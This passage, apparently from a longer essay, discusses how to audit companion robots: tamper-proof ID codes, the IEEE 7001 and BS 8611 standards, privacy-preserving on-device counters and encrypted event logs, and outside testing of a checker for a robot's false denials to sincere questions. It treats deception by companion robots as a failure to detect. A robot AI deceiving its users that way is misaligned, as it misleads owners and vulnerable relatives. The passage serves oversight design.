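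China's planned standard for humanoids would give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter, according to Xinhua. An investigator could then link a complaint to a particular machine, even after its owner had sold it. The code would be much more useful with a signed record of the software version and persona running at the time, because two identical bodies can behave differently. A public register linking codes to owners' names would be a bad idea for robots that people buy as sexual partners.

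Two technical standards could help organise an audit. IEEE 7001, published by the engineering association IEEE (2021), defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Separate levels suit a companion robot because some people who meet it, such as the owner's mother, may never see the manual. The standard includes psychological harm in its scope and gives care robots and chatbots as examples. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots that first appeared in 2016, helps designers identify hazards such as deception and excessive anthropomorphism. It offers guidance for a risk assessment but has no test for a robot to pass. Neither standard specifies an acceptable rate of false denials, so a regulator would have to choose one.

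### Keeping logs without recording the bedroom

A robot would be easiest to audit if it recorded everything it saw, heard and said, but it would also be the worst kind to have in a bedroom, because a leak could expose its owner's sex life, his divorce and his mother's confusion. A company would also be tempted to train its next model on the recordings.

Most of the proposed protocol avoids this problem because it uses test robots with invented memories. Checks in private homes matter mainly for catching rare failures and situations that no tester thought of. A small program inside Nell could detect a sincere question, judge the answer, add one to a counter and discard the words, so that only weekly totals left the house. But if the program made as many mistakes as the imagined grader, false alarms would far outnumber actual false denials. Nell could instead keep a flagged exchange for a few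 days and let the owner decide whether to send it to a regulator. When the question came from his mother, she or whoever decides for her should have a say too.

A second log could record events but no conversation, such as when a camera came on, when a technician connected, when Nell gave a notice and which software Nell was running. Even this log would reveal a good deal, including when Nell's owner goes to bed. The robot should encrypt it, the owner should hold the key, and any later change should be detectable.

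Deleting a robot's logs protects its owner, but it can also destroy evidence the owner needs. Xinhua reports that the planned Chinese standard would require robots to delete data after a set time, and manufacturers to destroy it irreversibly when they scrap a machine. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered the fault in Lita's memory about four months after the trial, so a 30-day limit would have erased the logs that exposed it. They could have found the fault without the conversations, because a count of how often Lita had merged a new observation with an old one would have shown zero. A robot could therefore keep such counts for years and delete the conversations within days.

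The company would probably write the checking program, so someone else has to test it. An outside auditor could play the program 100 scripted false denials and several thousand honest answers, and publish how many of each the program flagged. Regulators could then correct the weekly totals for the program's mistakes without hearing anything anyone said to Nell at home.
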